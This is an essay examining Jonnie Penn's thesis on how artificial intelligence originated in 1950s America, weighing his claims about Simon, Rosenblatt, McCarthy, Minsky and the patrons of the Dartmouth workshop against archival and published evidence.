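# Jonnie Penn's PhD thesis "Inventing Intelligence" (2020) and its account of where artificial intelligence came from

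## What the thesis claims, and what it is based on

Jonnie Penn's *Inventing Intelligence* is a history of how artificial intelligence (AI) began in the United States in the 1950s. Penn argues that the field's founders took many of their ideas from management, economics, commercial programming and military science, and that their work suited the priorities of American industry and the Cold War military. The founders' talk of minds, brains and learning made it hard to see where their ideas came from.

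Penn is a historian of information technology who teaches at Cambridge and co-directs a master's course there in AI ethics and society, according to the Berkman Klein Center's page *Jonnie Penn*. He completed his PhD thesis in 2020 in Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science, where Helen Curry supervised him. The subtitle begins *On the History of Complex Information Processing and Artificial Intelligence*, putting first the term that two of the field's founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, used for their own research before "artificial intelligence" became the standard name.

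Penn has not published the thesis as a book, and the book he is now developing comes from a later project on generative AI. Everything attributed to the thesis here comes from its public abstract and from *Animo nullius* (Penn, 2023), an article on AI's origin story that cites the thesis chapters by page, not from the full text.

### The story that Penn opposes

The usual account of AI's origins starts in the summer of 1956, when some twenty researchers attended a workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, some for only part of it. Penn notes that the most popular textbook on AI calls this "the birth of artificial intelligence". In this account, AI is a science of mind, begun by a few gifted people who saw that the new electronic computers could do more than arithmetic and set out to explain thought by building machines that could think.

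Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979) did the most to establish the usual story of the field's origins. It begins with the artificial intelligences of literature and of earlier workshops, and presents the modern field as the latest and most successful instance of "a long Western tradition". Daniel Crevier's *AI: The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence* followed in 1993. Both books rely mainly on interviews with the leading researchers. The story of an ancient dream and the story of a birth in 1956 are somewhat at odds, but a reader can finish either without asking who paid for the computers.

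Margaret Boden's two-volume *Mind as machine* (2006) has a much larger scope. It covers the whole of cognitive science, which her publisher describes as "the project of understanding the mind by modelling its workings". AI is one discipline in that project, alongside psychology, neuroscience and others. A notice of the book on a philosophy blog, *A New History of Cognitive Science*, praised Boden for tracing two rival approaches, symbolic AI and connectionism, to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. Symbolic AI models reasoning as the manipulation of symbols by rules, while connectionism models learning as changes in the connections of a network of simple units. McCulloch and Pitts had described nerve cells as logical switches, so the shared origin Boden identifies is a theory of the brain. Penn thinks historians have given too much weight to origins of that kind.

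Penn objects that these are internalist histories, which tell a science through its ideas and its people and leave money and institutions in the background. He takes this objection largely from others. In *AI thinks like a corporation—and that's worrying*, a 2018 essay for *The Economist* written while he was still a student, he repeated the historian Paul Edwards's remark that most writers see AI "mainly in intellectual terms". In 2023 he added Philip Mirowski's judgement that McCorduck "forged the template for subsequent histories", and Jamie Cohen-Cole's criticism that Boden treated the circumstances around the science as extraneous to it.

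Penn's example is the RAND Corporation, a think-tank supported by the US Air Force. In the mid-1950s RAND had perhaps the largest computing facility in the world, and Simon and Newell did their early work there. Yet historians who write of AI's "founding fathers", a phrase Penn thinks McCorduck probably introduced, treat the facility as a piece of luck.

The criticism seems fair as far as it goes. People asked twenty years later how they founded a science will mostly talk about their ideas. But Edwards (1996) acted on the criticism before Penn did. *The Closed World* does not reach the construction of AI until its eighth chapter, after chapters on the military's role in computer research, the SAGE air-defence system and operations research. Its publisher advertised it as a "radical alternative to the canonical histories".

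Andrew Mamo's Berkeley thesis, *Post-Industrial Engineering* (2011), is closer still to Penn's. Mamo argued that AI grew out of studies of mental work, in an attempt to automate routine decisions inside large organisations. This argument is a good part of the case Penn made nine years later. Mamo also warned against choosing between internal and external history, because the technical characteristics of the machines matter whoever pays for them.

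### Bureaucracies and computers

Penn's model for a different kind of history is Jon Agar's *The Government Machine* (2003), a study of the British civil service and its information technology. The service grew from 16,000 employees in 1797 to 460,000 in 1999. Agar noticed that such bureaucracies, which existed before digital computers, work rather like them. As Penn retold it in 2018, both process large amounts of information using a hierarchy of rules, which someone sets in advance and can later adapt.

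Agar also found a material link. In the 1820s the British government subsidised Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, a mechanical calculator, because it expected the machine to be useful to it. Agar therefore described Babbage's designs as "materialisations of state activity". Penn took from this the advice to read the histories of computing and the state side by side.

Arguing from resemblance is suggestive but risky. Agar admitted that he could not tell whether the resemblance was trivial or profound. Card games and church services also follow a hierarchy of rules, and nobody thinks that computers descend from them. The Babbage case is stronger because a government paid for the work and expected a return. To make the same claim about AI, a historian needs links of that sort, which means examining particular people's reading, jobs and grants.

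### Four researchers, nine years

In his thesis, Penn compares the early careers of four men whom historians often credit with laying the foundations of AI and machine learning. In the abstract, he lists the fields each man borrowed from.

"Inventing Intelligence" links Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, to management science and operations research. Operations research began in Britain during the Second World War as the use of mathematics and statistics to improve military operations, and businesses took it up afterwards. Management science uses formal and experimental methods to study decisions in organisations and try to improve them. RAND had one of the world's first laboratories for such experiments.

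The thesis traces the work of Frank Rosenblatt, who designed an early artificial neural network called the perceptron, to "Hayekian economics and instrumentalist statistics". Friedrich Hayek was an Austrian economist who held that a market coordinates knowledge scattered among many people, with nobody in charge. In instrumentalist statistics, the statistician looks for a function that fits the data and does not require it to express a law of nature. For example, one can predict the tides by adjusting a formula until it matches years of tide tables, instead of calculating them from the law of gravitation and the positions of the moon and sun. Penn takes this account of instrumentalist statistics from the historian Matthew Jones, who treats the perceptron as a prime case.

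John McCarthy, the mathematician who chose the name "artificial intelligence", drew on pedagogy and on automatic coding, the 1950s name for software that translates a programmer's instructions into machine code. Marvin Minsky, who founded the AI group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with McCarthy, drew on cybernetics. Norbert Wiener defined cybernetics in 1948 as "the study of control and communication in the animal and the machine" (quoted by Benjamin Peters).

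Including Rosenblatt strengthens the comparison a lot. He was a connectionist who thought of himself as an opponent of AI, while the other three were mostly on the symbolic side. If people who disagreed that much all borrowed from outside the study of the brain, the borrowing was not just one man's habit. The choice of four famous men is still somewhat odd, because Penn objects to histories that revolve around founding fathers, and three of the four are usually listed among them.

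Penn gives the period as "circa 1952 to 1961". The end date marks the publication in January 1961 of Minsky's paper "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence", which Penn thinks set the first research agenda for the next two decades. Opponents noticed the paper at once, and Rosenblatt (1962) referred his readers to it for "an entertaining statement of the views of the loyal opposition".

The year 1952 makes sense, although no single event in the thesis's abstract accounts for it. IBM released its first large scientific computer, the 701, that year, and Penn dates the tools that made programming much less laborious to the next five years. The United States had two working digital electronic computers in 1950, 243 in 1955 and 5,400 in 1960. Over the period, the number of people who could try out a theory of thinking on a machine grew from hardly anyone to quite a few.

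The thesis begins its history in 1952, after McCulloch and Pitts's paper of 1943 and Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, another common choice for the field's starting point. In their introduction *Histories of artificial intelligence* (2023), Ali, Dick and colleagues, including Penn, dismiss both Turing's paper and Dartmouth as "conventional origin myths". They may be right, but a history that opens in 1952 will make brain research look less important than one that opens in 1943, unless its author covers the earlier brain research as carefully as Simon's work on administration, which also dates from the 1940s.

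Much of the military money arrived after 1961. Penn cites the sociologist James Fleck, who attributed the lasting influence of McCarthy, Minsky, Simon and Newell to their monopoly on US military funding after 1963. Penn adds that historians have yet to separate commercial from military influence after 1960.

### The archives

The footnotes of the 2023 article give a fair idea of Penn's sources. He cites McCarthy's papers at Stanford, including undated notes on method, and the Library of Congress papers of Nathaniel Rochester, the IBM engineer who helped convene the Dartmouth workshop. He also uses memos and letters from 1955, held at the Rockefeller Archive Center in New York State, in which foundation officers wondered whether to fund the workshop at all. He cites a July 1956 document by Minsky from the papers of Ray Solomonoff, who attended the workshop. His other sources include a 1991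 oral history interview with Rochester and published works by Simon and Minsky. Penn says he consulted the Solomonoff material in December 2016 and the Rochester papers in March 2017, so this was very likely research for the thesis.

The article's coverage is uneven. It is extensive for McCarthy, IBM and Dartmouth, but there are no archival references for Simon or Rosenblatt. For Simon, Penn cites published works and pages 44 to 81 of the thesis. For Rosenblatt, he cites nothing that Rosenblatt wrote and refers the reader to pages 82 to 116. Pages 116 to 158 deal with McCarthy and the language of computing. Penn cites no pages for Minsky's debt to cybernetics, so that pairing has the least support outside the abstract.

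The gap matters little for Simon, who acknowledged his influences in print. Rosenblatt's case is harder, because a reader has to know which ideas he took from Hayek and which the two merely shared.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Penn tends not to separate his arguments, but a reader can accept one without the others. His claim about ideas is that AI's founders borrowed concepts from the study of organisations and markets. To establish this, a historian has to find a concept in both the earlier work and the program or model, and show how it got from one to the other.

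Penn's claim about patrons is that corporations and the military made the field possible. This is separate from whether AI borrowed ideas from companies, since IBM could have funded a pure theory of mind. The abstract has little on the claim beyond a reference to the mobilisation of "civilian-led military science". In 2023 Penn went further and argued that AI's fit with corporate aims helped it enter universities, where its researchers could train students and award degrees. Cybernetics largely lacked that access.

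Penn also claims that talk of minds hid both the borrowing and the patrons. In the abstract he makes this claim about one text, Minsky's 1961 paper, which he says "simultaneously consolidated and obscured" the field's entanglements. In the article he extends it to the founders generally. McCarthy's private notes complicate the claim. He wrote that "The artificial intelligence problem will settle the main problems of epistemology" (the theory of knowledge), and he seems to have believed it, since he had no sponsor to impress in his own notebook. Sincere talk can still hide things, but a historian who makes this claim should say whether he means the talk was sincere or cynical.

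Penn ends the abstract with a broader claim, that comparisons between minds and computers helped make it normal in the United States to organise social behaviour by mathematics. The thesis stops in 1961, so it can show where those comparisons came from but hardly how they affected American society over the following decades.

The argument in the abstract is broader than "AI came from corporate and military administration", which is close to the headline of the *Economist* essay. Administration is the source only for Simon. Rosenblatt drew on an economist interested in markets, where order arises without an administrator, and McCarthy drew on a programming technique and teaching. Minsky drew on cybernetics, a science that dealt with animals as well as machines, and Wiener's book *Cybernetics* came out of research in mathematical biology.

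## Ideas borrowed from organisations and markets: Simon and Rosenblatt

Herbert Simon worked for the International City Managers' Association in Chicago from 1936 to 1939 and took a doctorate in political science in 1943, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*. His book *Administrative Behavior* (1947) grew out of the doctorate. Penn argues that Simon, Newell and J. Clifford Shaw reused parts of the book in the Logic Theory Machine, the theorem-proving program they designed at RAND in 1955–56. This is the easiest of Penn's claims about borrowing to check, because Simon wrote the book and helped design the program.

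### Decisions and their premises

In *Administrative Behavior*, Simon complained that writers on administration studied how organisations carry out decisions but neglected how they reach them. He treated a decision as a conclusion from premises. Some premises are factual, such as how fast a fire spreads through a wooden house, and others state an aim, such as keeping fire losses low.

Most people in an organisation choose few of the premises on which they base their decisions. In a fire department, one of Simon's examples, the city sets the aim of reducing fire losses. The chief accepts that aim and picks two means to it, preventing fires and putting them out. Putting out fires in one district then becomes a station captain's aim, and the captain has to find the means to do it. The means chosen at each level become the aims of the level below. Firefighters still make decisions, but orders,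 training and standing rules have already settled most of the premises.

Simon thought organisations worked this way because nobody, city officials included, has the time or knowledge to compare every possible course of action. When most of the premises are fixed in advance, a person of ordinary ability can decide sensibly about the rest.

### Proving a theorem by rules of thumb

The Logic Theory Machine worked on theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. For each proof, the program started with the theorem, a handful of axioms and any theorems it had already proved. It was allowed three moves. It could replace every occurrence of a letter with the same expression. It could use a definition to swap one logical connective for another. And if it had "A" and "A implies B", it could conclude "B".

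In principle, a computer could find any proof by trying every possible sequence of steps. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that one such procedure would take thousands of years to prove a single modest theorem. Their program instead worked mostly backwards from the theorem, using heuristics to decide what to try.

One of the theorems it had to prove is "(p implies not-p) implies not-p". In words, a statement that implies its own falsehood is false. The proof is short:

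1. Take the axiom "(A or A) implies A".
2. Put "not-p" for A. This gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p".
3. *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q". So "not-p or not-p" means the same as "p implies not-p".
4. Swap one for the other, and the result is "(p implies not-p) implies not-p".

Each step is trivial to carry out but hard to choose, because there are other axioms and endlessly many expressions that could replace A. Comparing the axiom with the theorem narrows the choice a lot. Both have "implies" in the middle, and on the right the axiom has A where the theorem has "not-p", which suggests substituting "not-p" for A. The only difference left is then an "or" where the theorem has "implies", and the definition of "implies" removes it.

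Formal logic supplied the axioms, the definition and the permitted moves. Penn traces two other elements, decision premises and means–ends analysis, to administrative theory, and he thinks the designers used them to limit the complexity the program had to handle. Like the station captain, the program is given its aim and premises from above and makes only the remaining decisions. It also compares its current state with its goal and looks for a move that reduces the difference, which is the core of means–ends analysis. But means–ends analysis is a better description of the trio's next program, the General Problem Solver, where they made it a general method under that name. The Logic Theory Machine had little more than the matching step above.

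The designers gave the program the first 52 theorems of *Principia*, and it proved 38. Most of its failures happened because it ran out of time or memory. In the summer of 1958, the logician Hao Wang programmed an IBM 704 with a systematic method from mathematical logic, which always ends in a proof or a disproof for theorems of this kind. He reported in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) that his program proved all 52 in less than five minutes, and he criticised his rivals for having "failed even to kill the chicken with their butcher's knife". One theorem that had taken the Logic Theory Machine 12 minutes took Wang's program about three seconds.

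Wang's result helps Penn's case. If the designers only wanted proofs, they chose a poor method. Simon told such critics that he and Newell wanted to simulate how people solve problems, and people do not work through Wang's procedure in their heads. So the interest in rules of thumb came from outside logic, though this doesn't show whether it came from the study of managers or of mathematicians.

### The trouble with profit

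Penn says the framework of *Administrative Behavior* requires an organisation with one coherent, unchanging motive, "specifically the capitalist prerogative to maximize profit". If that were right, the Logic Theory Machine would derive from a theory of the capitalist firm. Penn's 2023 argument that AI's theoretical origins lie in capitalism depends on this link.

It does not fit the book, because Simon drew heavily on public administration, and public bodies such as fire departments do not make profits. He did judge decisions by their efficiency, meaning that an organisation should get as much as it can of whatever it values from the resources it has. A business can use profit to measure this, but a city department has to find some other measure, and Simon spent a good part of the book on how hard that is.

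Simon also came to doubt that people usually maximise anything. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, he studied budgets in the recreation department of Milwaukee, his home town, and decided that the economists' framework of maximising utility "was hopeless". The managers took last year's budget and made small changes. From observations like this, Simon developed the idea of satisficing, his word for accepting the first good-enough option instead of searching for the best.

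Penn could drop the profit motive and keep most of his case. Both the program and Simon's official need a fixed aim that comes from outside. Satisficing may be a better link than the two links Penn names, because the Logic Theory Machine stops at the first proof it finds, without looking for a shorter one. But this version of the argument connects AI with bureaucracy in general, including public bureaucracy, so it gives little support to a claim about capitalism.

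### What Simon remembered

As with Agar's bureaucracies, a resemblance between two things does not show that one came from the other, even when the same person produced both. Simon could have taken the idea from the same source both times. Means and ends are an old topic in philosophy and psychology, and *Administrative Behavior* drew on psychologists such as Edward Tolman, who studied purposive behaviour in rats.

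Simon's own testimony is better evidence. In the 1990s the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein sent him a manuscript on the origin of the idea that the mind is a computer. They argued that scientists often turn their tools into theories, and that Simon had done so with the computer. He had learned to program an IBM 701 in the summer of 1954, and later that summer he began to think of people and computers alike as systems that manipulate symbols. On this account, the computer was the decisive influence on his thinking, and city managers had little effect.

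Simon agreed that the computer was crucial, but added that only people who already thought of humans as information processors could have used it that way. He wrote to Gigerenzer and Goldstein that it was "no accident" that the first to do so had been studying how decision makers process information. They had done this, he said, in organisation studies at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and in a large RAND experiment on an Air Force early warning station. Without that work, he thought, he and Newell would have been as blind as the engineers and mathematicians.

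This closely matches Penn's claim, and it covers both management and military research. The *Brief Biography* from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, gives the same order of events. By about 1955 Simon had concluded that he needed a theory of human problem solving to understand decision making more deeply, and that he needed computers to study human problem solving.

Simon wrote the letters some forty years after the events, and having spent his life joining disciplines, he had a reason to remember the story as one of disciplines joining. But historians can check his comparison with McCarthy and Minsky. He pointed out that they had independently thought of using computers to model symbolic processes, but had come to the idea from formal logic and had "no glimpse of heuristic search". If people without a background in organisations missed heuristic search, that background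 probably mattered.

Newell had another route to heuristics, though. As an undergraduate at Stanford he took classes with the mathematician George Pólya, whose *How to Solve It* (1945) teaches rules of thumb for finding proofs. In a memoir of Newell on the National Academy of Sciences website (2024), Simon wrote that this experience showed Newell that one could investigate the process of discovery. He added that Pólya's book had introduced many people to heuristic, "including me". This is a difficulty for Penn's account, because both men knew Pólya's book, and a book on how mathematicians find proofs is a more obvious source for a theorem-proving program than a book on administration.

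Before the program ran on a computer, Simon and Newell tried it out on people. Simon's wife, his children and several graduate students each played the part of one subroutine. Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared this to the office of human calculators that Gaspard de Prony had organised in revolutionary France. Simon replied that he was delighted and had never thought of the parallel. Anyone looking for signs of bureaucracy in early AI would have counted the experiment as good evidence, but if Simon is to be believed, Prony's office did not influence it, even though he knew the story well and had told it in public in 1957.

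### An after-dinner speech

Simon told the Prony story in a lecture to the Operations Research Society of America. Penn's 2018 essay and 2023 article differ on where Simon gave it. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), resolves the discrepancy by placing the lecture at the banquet of the society's twelfth national meeting, in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957. Simon delivered the lecture, but the content was joint work with Newell.

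The speakers proposed Charles Babbage as the "patron saint" of operations research, half a century before Frederick Taylor, the founder of scientific management. They also credited the invention of the computer to the economist Adam Smith. The extract in Conversable Economist's *How Adam Smith's Idea of the Division of Labor* (2019) gives the reasoning. Prony had to produce an enormous set of mathematical tables, including the logarithms of every number up to 200,000, and knew he would not live to finish them. In a bookshop he opened *The Wealth of Nations* at the passage on pin-making, where Smith shows how much more workers produce when each does one small operation. Prony decided to produce logarithms the same way. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a middle group prepared the work, and 70 or 80 people with little training did the additions and subtractions. Babbage saw that a machine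 could replace this last group, and set out to build one.

Penn emphasises the lecture as a rare case in which AI's founders placed their work in the history of manufacturing. It is good evidence of how they presented themselves to operations researchers, but much weaker evidence of where their ideas came from. It was a dinner speech to an audience that would enjoy hearing that its profession had invented the computer. Simon said he liked the story because it gave "underdogs" from soft fields like economics something to use against the physicists, and he later told Gigerenzer and Goldstein that he hoped it was true. Smith, Prony and Babbage are part of the history of the computer, but they do not explain why anyone would make a computer search for proofs by rules of thumb.

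The lecture was mainly about the future of operations research. In an extract in Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020), Simon and Newell admitted that the field had so far dealt mainly with well-structured problems. They offered heuristic programs as the way to tackle the rest. They were therefore presenting their work to managers and military planners as an advance in their audience's own field, which fits Penn's argument better than the story about pins does.

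In the same speech Simon announced that there were now machines "that think, that learn and that create". The mathematician Richard Bellman objected that it was irresponsible to use such words about machines without explaining them. Simon and Newell replied that the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans". Because Simon credited Adam Smith in the speech where he made these claims, it is hard to argue that his talk of minds hid the debt to economics and management.

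### The perceptron and *The Sensory Order*

Frank Rosenblatt was a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, and the Office of Naval Research paid for much of his work. His perceptron learns to sort inputs into classes without explicit rules for recognising each class.

In the later textbook version, a perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight and adds up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold, the perceptron fires. After a mistake, a training rule changes the weights of the inputs that were active, raising them if the perceptron should have fired and lowering them if it should not have.

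Suppose a perceptron has three light detectors and should fire when the first and third are lit. The weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. With the first and third detectors lit, the total is

1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3

This is below 0.5, so the perceptron fails to fire when it should. The training rule adds, say, 0.2 to each active weight. The weights are now 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, and the same pattern gives a total of 0.7, so the perceptron fires. The second weight has not changed, because the second detector was dark. That weight is still too high, since the second detector alone would make the perceptron fire. The rule will have to lower it after a later mistake. Rosenblatt's own models were messier, with a layer of randomly wired units between the detectors and the response.

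*Inventing Intelligence* connects this work with "Hayekian economics", and in the 2023 article Penn says that Rosenblatt explained the mind through Hayek's notion of decentralised markets. In his 1958 paper on the perceptron, Rosenblatt did name Hayek and the Canadian neuropsychologist Donald Hebb as the most suggestive sources for his theory. But the book by Hayek that he cited, *The Sensory Order* (1952), is about psychology.

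In that book, Hayek asked why things look, sound and feel the way they do. The senses do not simply copy physical properties. For example, pure yellow light looks the same as a suitable mixture of red and green light, though the two are physically different. Hayek answered that the brain classifies stimuli. A nerve impulse has no quality of its own, and its contribution to experience depends on which other impulses it sets off. Two stimuli seem alike to the extent that they have the same effects in the network. The connections come from experience, because impulses that often occur together become linked.

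This resembles Hayek's account of markets. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he described how, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of users economise on it without knowing why it is scarce. Similarly, no single nerve fibre contains the classification. In a perceptron, too, what the system has learned is spread over many weights, none of which means much alone.

The resemblance is limited because the perceptron in the example needs a trainer who already knows the right answer and reports every mistake, and Hayek argued that nobody could do this for a market. Rosenblatt also experimented with perceptrons that organised themselves without a trainer. These are closer to Hayek's view of markets, but they are not what made the machine famous.

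The dates are a bigger problem for Penn. Hayek drafted his theory of the senses in 1920, as a student in Vienna, long before he wrote about knowledge and prices. If one theory shaped the other, the psychology could well have shaped the economics. The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli thinks that Hayek turned ideas about pattern recognition into a principle of the market. Pasquinelli also calls it a simplification to say that Hayek invented connectionism. McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper came out before Hayek's book, and in 1949 Hebb proposed that a connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to fire the other. Hebb's proposal is at least as close to adjustable weights as anything in Hayek.

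Rosenblatt acknowledged debts to a brain researcher and to the economist Hayek, but what he took from Hayek was apparently a theory of perception. To show that he also borrowed from economics, a historian would need evidence that he read Hayek on markets and used what he read. Without that evidence, the case for Rosenblatt is weaker than the case for Simon, who had done the administrative research himself.

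Instrumentalist statistics, Penn's other source for Rosenblatt's ideas, fits the perceptron much better, since the training rule only adjusts numbers until the answers are right. Rosenblatt dismissed the work of AI researchers as "paper exercises" that ignored biological evidence. Penn replies that Rosenblatt never stated the limits of his own statistical models, and that he was merely more faithful to biology than his opponents were.

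### Treating the two camps as one

Simon and Rosenblatt both believed that mathematics could capture complex mental processes and that the digital computer was the right tool for doing it. Both also expected the work to produce an abstract language for describing thought. Penn thinks most histories of AI hide this common ground by focusing on the rivalry between symbolic AI and connectionism, which have alternated in fashion. He calls that focus distracting and sets it aside.

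Both men held the belief about mathematics, but so did many scientists of the 1950s who had nothing to do with AI. The belief about computers fits Rosenblatt less well. He simulated his first perceptron on an IBM 704, but then built a special machine, the Mark I, with 400 photocells and with electric motors to turn the dials that stored its weights. This suggests he didn't think a digital computer was all he needed.

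Penn sets aside the rivalry between symbolic AI and connectionism and asks where both camps got their ideas, which a history of the quarrel would probably not do. Much of the difference between the camps reappears in their sources. Simon took from administration the idea that superiors set the aims and subordinates search for the means. Rosenblatt took from Hayek the idea that many small connections produce an order that none of them contains. If Penn is right that Hayek's model of the brain is really a model of a market, then the division between the two camps looks a lot like the division between an administrative hierarchy and a market.

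## Patrons, computers and the name: McCarthy, Minsky and the Dartmouth workshop

Penn's claim about patrons is easier to document than his claim about borrowed ideas, because foundations and companies keep records of what they fund. The influence of that funding is harder to establish, since a patron can fund research without choosing the problems, and even one who chooses them may not change how anyone thinks about them.

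### A modest gamble

McCarthy first asked the Rockefeller Foundation for money in February 1955, the month he left Stanford to become an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College. Grace Solomonoff gives the date of the request in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, which draws on the notes her late husband took at the workshop. Warren Weaver, the foundation's director of natural sciences, sent McCarthy to Robert Morison, who ran biological and medical research. Privately, Weaver told Morison that he was "very doubtful that the RF ought to do anything about this".

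In the formal proposal that summer, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for "a 2 month, 10 man study of artificial intelligence". Their co-authors were Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, the founder of information theory. They requested $13,500, and Morison approved $7,500, which he called a "modest gamble". He thought mathematical theories of the brain were still "pre-Newtonian" and urged the organisers to invite psychologists, "if only for the purpose of keeping the group from speculating too wildly".

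Penn thinks Rockefeller backed such contentious research partly because it, like similar foundations, wanted academics to help secure American dominance over the Soviet Union. That may be true of the foundation in general, but in the letters Penn quotes, Weaver and Morison worry about the science and don't mention the Soviet Union. Rockefeller funded the workshop reluctantly and had little say in its programme. Morison wanted more expertise on the brain than the organisers did, but by Penn's account he did not get the psychologists he had hoped for.

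The small grant did affect the meeting. McCarthy had wanted the whole group to stay all summer, but he later said that Rockefeller had not given "anywhere near enough money for that", and that people had other commitments and came for different short periods.

### Who came

Penn counts seven of the "twenty or so core participants" as affiliated with IBM, three with Bell Laboratories, two with RAND and twelve with MIT. These add up to 24, not including McCarthy's own college. Some people may be counted twice, since Shannon, for example, was moving from Bell Laboratories to MIT at about that time.

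The count also looks too high if it covers only people who attended. Ray Solomonoff listed 20, one of them only as "Shoulder's friend". Four worked for IBM, one (Shannon) worked for Bell Laboratories, and perhaps half a dozen had a post or a student place at MIT. Another participant, Trenchard More, listed 32 names, mixing people who came with people someone had only suggested. His list adds two more Bell engineers, and Norbert Wiener and Walter Pitts of MIT. Penn probably counted from a list of this kind.

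Attendance was also low. Three to about eight people came to a typical daily session, and in the week of July 16 the same four came every day. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Solomonoff stayed for all eight weeks, and none of them worked for IBM, Bell Laboratories or RAND. Companies did pay their employees' salaries while they attended, as Penn says, but this contributed less than his numbers suggest.

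No sponsor seems to have set the agenda. On August 7 McCarthy asked the group whether they would work together on chess, possibly using an IBM 704, but they never agreed on a project. Minsky was "very much against chess". Arthur Samuel of IBM thought checkers would do just as well, and Rochester preferred problems from a probability textbook but would go along with McCarthy if nobody had a better idea.

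Minsky, in turn, influenced one project at IBM. He described a machine that would prove theorems in plane geometry by drawing diagrams to suggest intermediate steps. Rochester liked the idea so much that he took it back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter developed it into a working program.

Penn does have one piece of evidence that sponsors influenced the choice of problems. He reports that Ray Solomonoff credited the Logic Theory Machine with solving "the demo to sponsor problem", the need to show funders that something worked. But Penn's source is a set of notes that Solomonoff wrote in 2005, after a film-maker had interviewed him. In the passage that Grace Solomonoff quotes from them, he contrasts his preference for very easy problems with most other people's wish to work on hard ones that would prove their techniques useful. The remark is perceptive about the field, but it is weak evidence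 about RAND in 1956.

### McCarthy learns to program, then teaches it

IBM did far more for McCarthy than Rockefeller did. Neither Stanford nor Dartmouth had a stored-program computer, and he had never tried to program one before 1955. By then the physicist Philip Morse, a founder of operations research, had persuaded MIT to open a computing centre that IBM would pay for and that 25 other New England colleges could share. McCarthy became Dartmouth's representative and through this role met Rochester, who invited him to spend the summer of 1955 at IBM.

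The centre had 18,000 square feet and a staff of 25. In return for using it, McCarthy had to "sell the idea" of computing to other academics. He told them that programming would sooner or later become "as basic a part of a scientific education as calculus". They were receptive, and professors made up 40 per cent of his students. In September 1957 he moved to MIT on a fellowship, and a year later he and Minsky started the MIT Artificial Intelligence Project with two programmers, a secretary, a typewriting machine and six graduate students.

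McCarthy's link with IBM is Penn's best case of a patron making a career possible. IBM's motive was probably commercial, since a professor who can program is likely to want a computer. But McCarthy had asked Rockefeller to pay for his seminar before he spent the summer at IBM, so his aim didn't come from the company.

McCarthy's methods had roots in automatic coding. A program that solves a problem by splitting it into smaller problems and applying itself to each has to store its place in the larger problem before it starts on a smaller one, then return to that place afterwards. Minsky pointed out in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* that the loops in FORTRAN, IBM's language for scientific programming, did not allow for this. Newell, Shaw and Simon worked out techniques for it at RAND, and Gelernter extended FORTRAN to do some of it. Lisp, the language McCarthy designed in 1958, does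 all of this bookkeeping automatically. It therefore owed something to work at both IBM and RAND, so the patrons' laboratories did shape the ideas here, at least those about how to write a program that reasons.

The influence of teaching is less clear. The teaching described in the 2023 article is mostly McCarthy's job of getting professors to program, which explains how he got access to a machine and an audience. His 1958 paper "Programs with Common Sense" proposed a program that people could improve by telling it things. Spending his days explaining computers may have made him want one he could talk to, but this is a guess.

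### Military money

Several of the commercial patrons were also military contractors. IBM's 701 began as the "Defense Calculator". Rochester, who designed it, recalled that his team had promoted automatic coding to IBM's management as a patriotic act during the Korean War. According to Penn, IBM earned more in the 1950s from its contracts for SAGE, the air-defence system, than from leasing its own machines. The company also hired an offshoot of RAND to write the SAGE software.

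SAGE was a source of IBM's money, but the Air Force was paying IBM to help track aircraft, not to study thought. The Air Force had a closer link to artificial intelligence through RAND, which it supported and where Newell and Simon did their work. Simon said that an experiment there on an early warning station had prepared them to see people as information processors.

Rosenblatt had defence money too, through the Office of Naval Research and the Institute for Defense Analysis. He thought of himself as an opponent of AI, so his grants suggest that in the 1950s the armed services were still willing to pay for rival approaches, even if they had chosen the general subject.

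Large-scale funding came later. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, describes ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, as the primary funder of American AI from its early years into the 1990s. The department set up ARPA in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, after the Dartmouth workshop had taken place and Newell, Shaw and Simon had designed the Logic Theory Machine. Garvey argues that Simon and Newell helped attract ARPA's money with their 1957 lecture to operations researchers, in which they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. If he is right, the researchers influenced ARPA at least as much as it influenced them.

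Penn traces AI to capitalism in the article, but admits that historians have yet to separate commercial from military influence after 1960. Until they do, they cannot say how much of the patrons' influence was due to capitalism and how much to the Cold War.

### The comparison with cybernetics

Penn claims that AI's fit with corporate aims helped it into the universities. He supports this by comparing AI with cybernetics, which had similar ambitions but did not become an established discipline. He relies on the historian Andrew Pickering, who argued that cybernetics lacked "access to the means of reproduction: the educational system". Its main gatherings were the Macy Conferences in the United States and the Ratio Club in Britain, and neither could train students or award degrees.

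But cybernetics had patrons. Penn himself mentions that Weaver and Morison, who hesitated over Dartmouth, had already funded the research behind Wiener's *Cybernetics*. Wiener also had a university post, as a professor at MIT. Pickering's book is mainly about the British cyberneticians, and his description fits them better than it fits Wiener.

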